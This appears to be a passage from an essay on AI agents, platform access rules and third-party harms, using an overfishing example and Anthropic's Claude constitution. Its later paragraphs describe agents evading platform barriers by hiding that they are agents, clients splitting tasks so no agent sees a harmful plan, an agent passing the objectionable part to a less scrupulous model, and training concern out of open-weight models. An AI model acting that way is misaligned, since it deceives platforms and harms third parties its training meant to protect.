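Online platforms can refuse agents entry or set conditions for their trades. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, think that American platforms already have too much freedom to shut agents out. They propose three principles:

- *Delegation*. People who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent.
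- *Transparency*. Platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves and show that a user has authorised them.
- *Proportional restriction*. Platforms should restrict agents only to prevent harms for which there is evidence. A restriction should actually serve its purpose, be the mildest one that works, and do more good than harm.

To apply these principles, they suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, act against platforms that secretly block agents. They also suggest that legislators set common standards for identifying agents and require platforms to disclose their restrictions. Senator Mark Warner released a similar draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, in June 2026.

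These proposals are mainly meant to strengthen users against platforms. Third parties matter chiefly as a reason to restrict an agent, for instance to protect their privacy, prevent fraud or stop the agent from doing what its user could not lawfully do. Such restrictions help people whom the law already protects, but they do little for future users of a fishery if overfishing is legal, because an agent that arranges the overfishing is only doing what its owner is entitled to do.

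A platform for trading fishing quotas might still refuse agents' trades that would deplete a stock, and evidence about the stock would show a concrete harm. But if the owners could make the same trades by telephone, restricting only agents would not protect the stock, so the restriction would probably fail the requirement that it serve its purpose. Banning such trades for everybody would protect the stock better and raise no issue about access for agents.

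Agents could respond to an imposed rule by taking their users to another platform. Suppose a platform enforces a floor of 15 for future users, and present users lose 10 as a result. If they would lose only 2 by moving to a platform without a floor, an agent loyal to them will advise them to move. The platform would then lose their fees, so it has a reason not to introduce the floor. The rule holds only if every platform has it or if present users would lose more than 10 by moving.

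Agents can also stay on a platform and hide that they are agents. Pattison and colleagues describe agents that work through a user's own logged-in browser, solve the puzzles meant to keep machines out, and avoid mouse movements that would reveal them. Whenever platforms put up a new barrier, developers soon find a way round it. Compulsory identification would make hiding riskier for honest companies, but an agent that identifies itself can still choose the platform with the weakest rules.

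### Binding them through training

Developers can build concern for others into the agent itself, so that it is present wherever the agent acts. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution asks Claude to care about the people its actions affect as well as those it works for. When a client's wishes conflict with third parties' wellbeing, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. The constitution also lists the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally among the many things Claude should weigh when deciding whether to help with something that could do harm.

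The constitution is more specific about negotiation. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent its interests, which is sensible when the other side has its own agent. Hens and future users mostly have no agent and are not the other side in the negotiation, so they depend on the general instruction to weigh harm to third parties, which sets no minimum and gives no weights. Claude might warn a boat owner about the fish stock, suggest a gentler plan, or refuse to help with something clearly destructive. It is unlikely to turn down ordinary legal work for a fishing company because, like a contractor, it can follow a safety code only after somebody else has written one.

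A client can get round such training without persuading the agent to ignore it. One agent could forecast fish prices, another plan the routes and a third negotiate fuel contracts, without any of them knowing that the boats will overfish. An agent that did see the whole plan could hand the objectionable part to a model less likely to refuse it. In deciding whether to do so, the agent would have to weigh its loyalty to the client against its concern for third parties, and the constitution leaves that to its judgement.

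Anthropic can also revise its constitution, which covers only its general-access models. If those models' concern for others costs a company money, the company can choose another developer's agent. A law requiring all developers to train the same concern into their models would limit that choice, but a company could still download a model with public weights, run it on its own computers and train the concern out.
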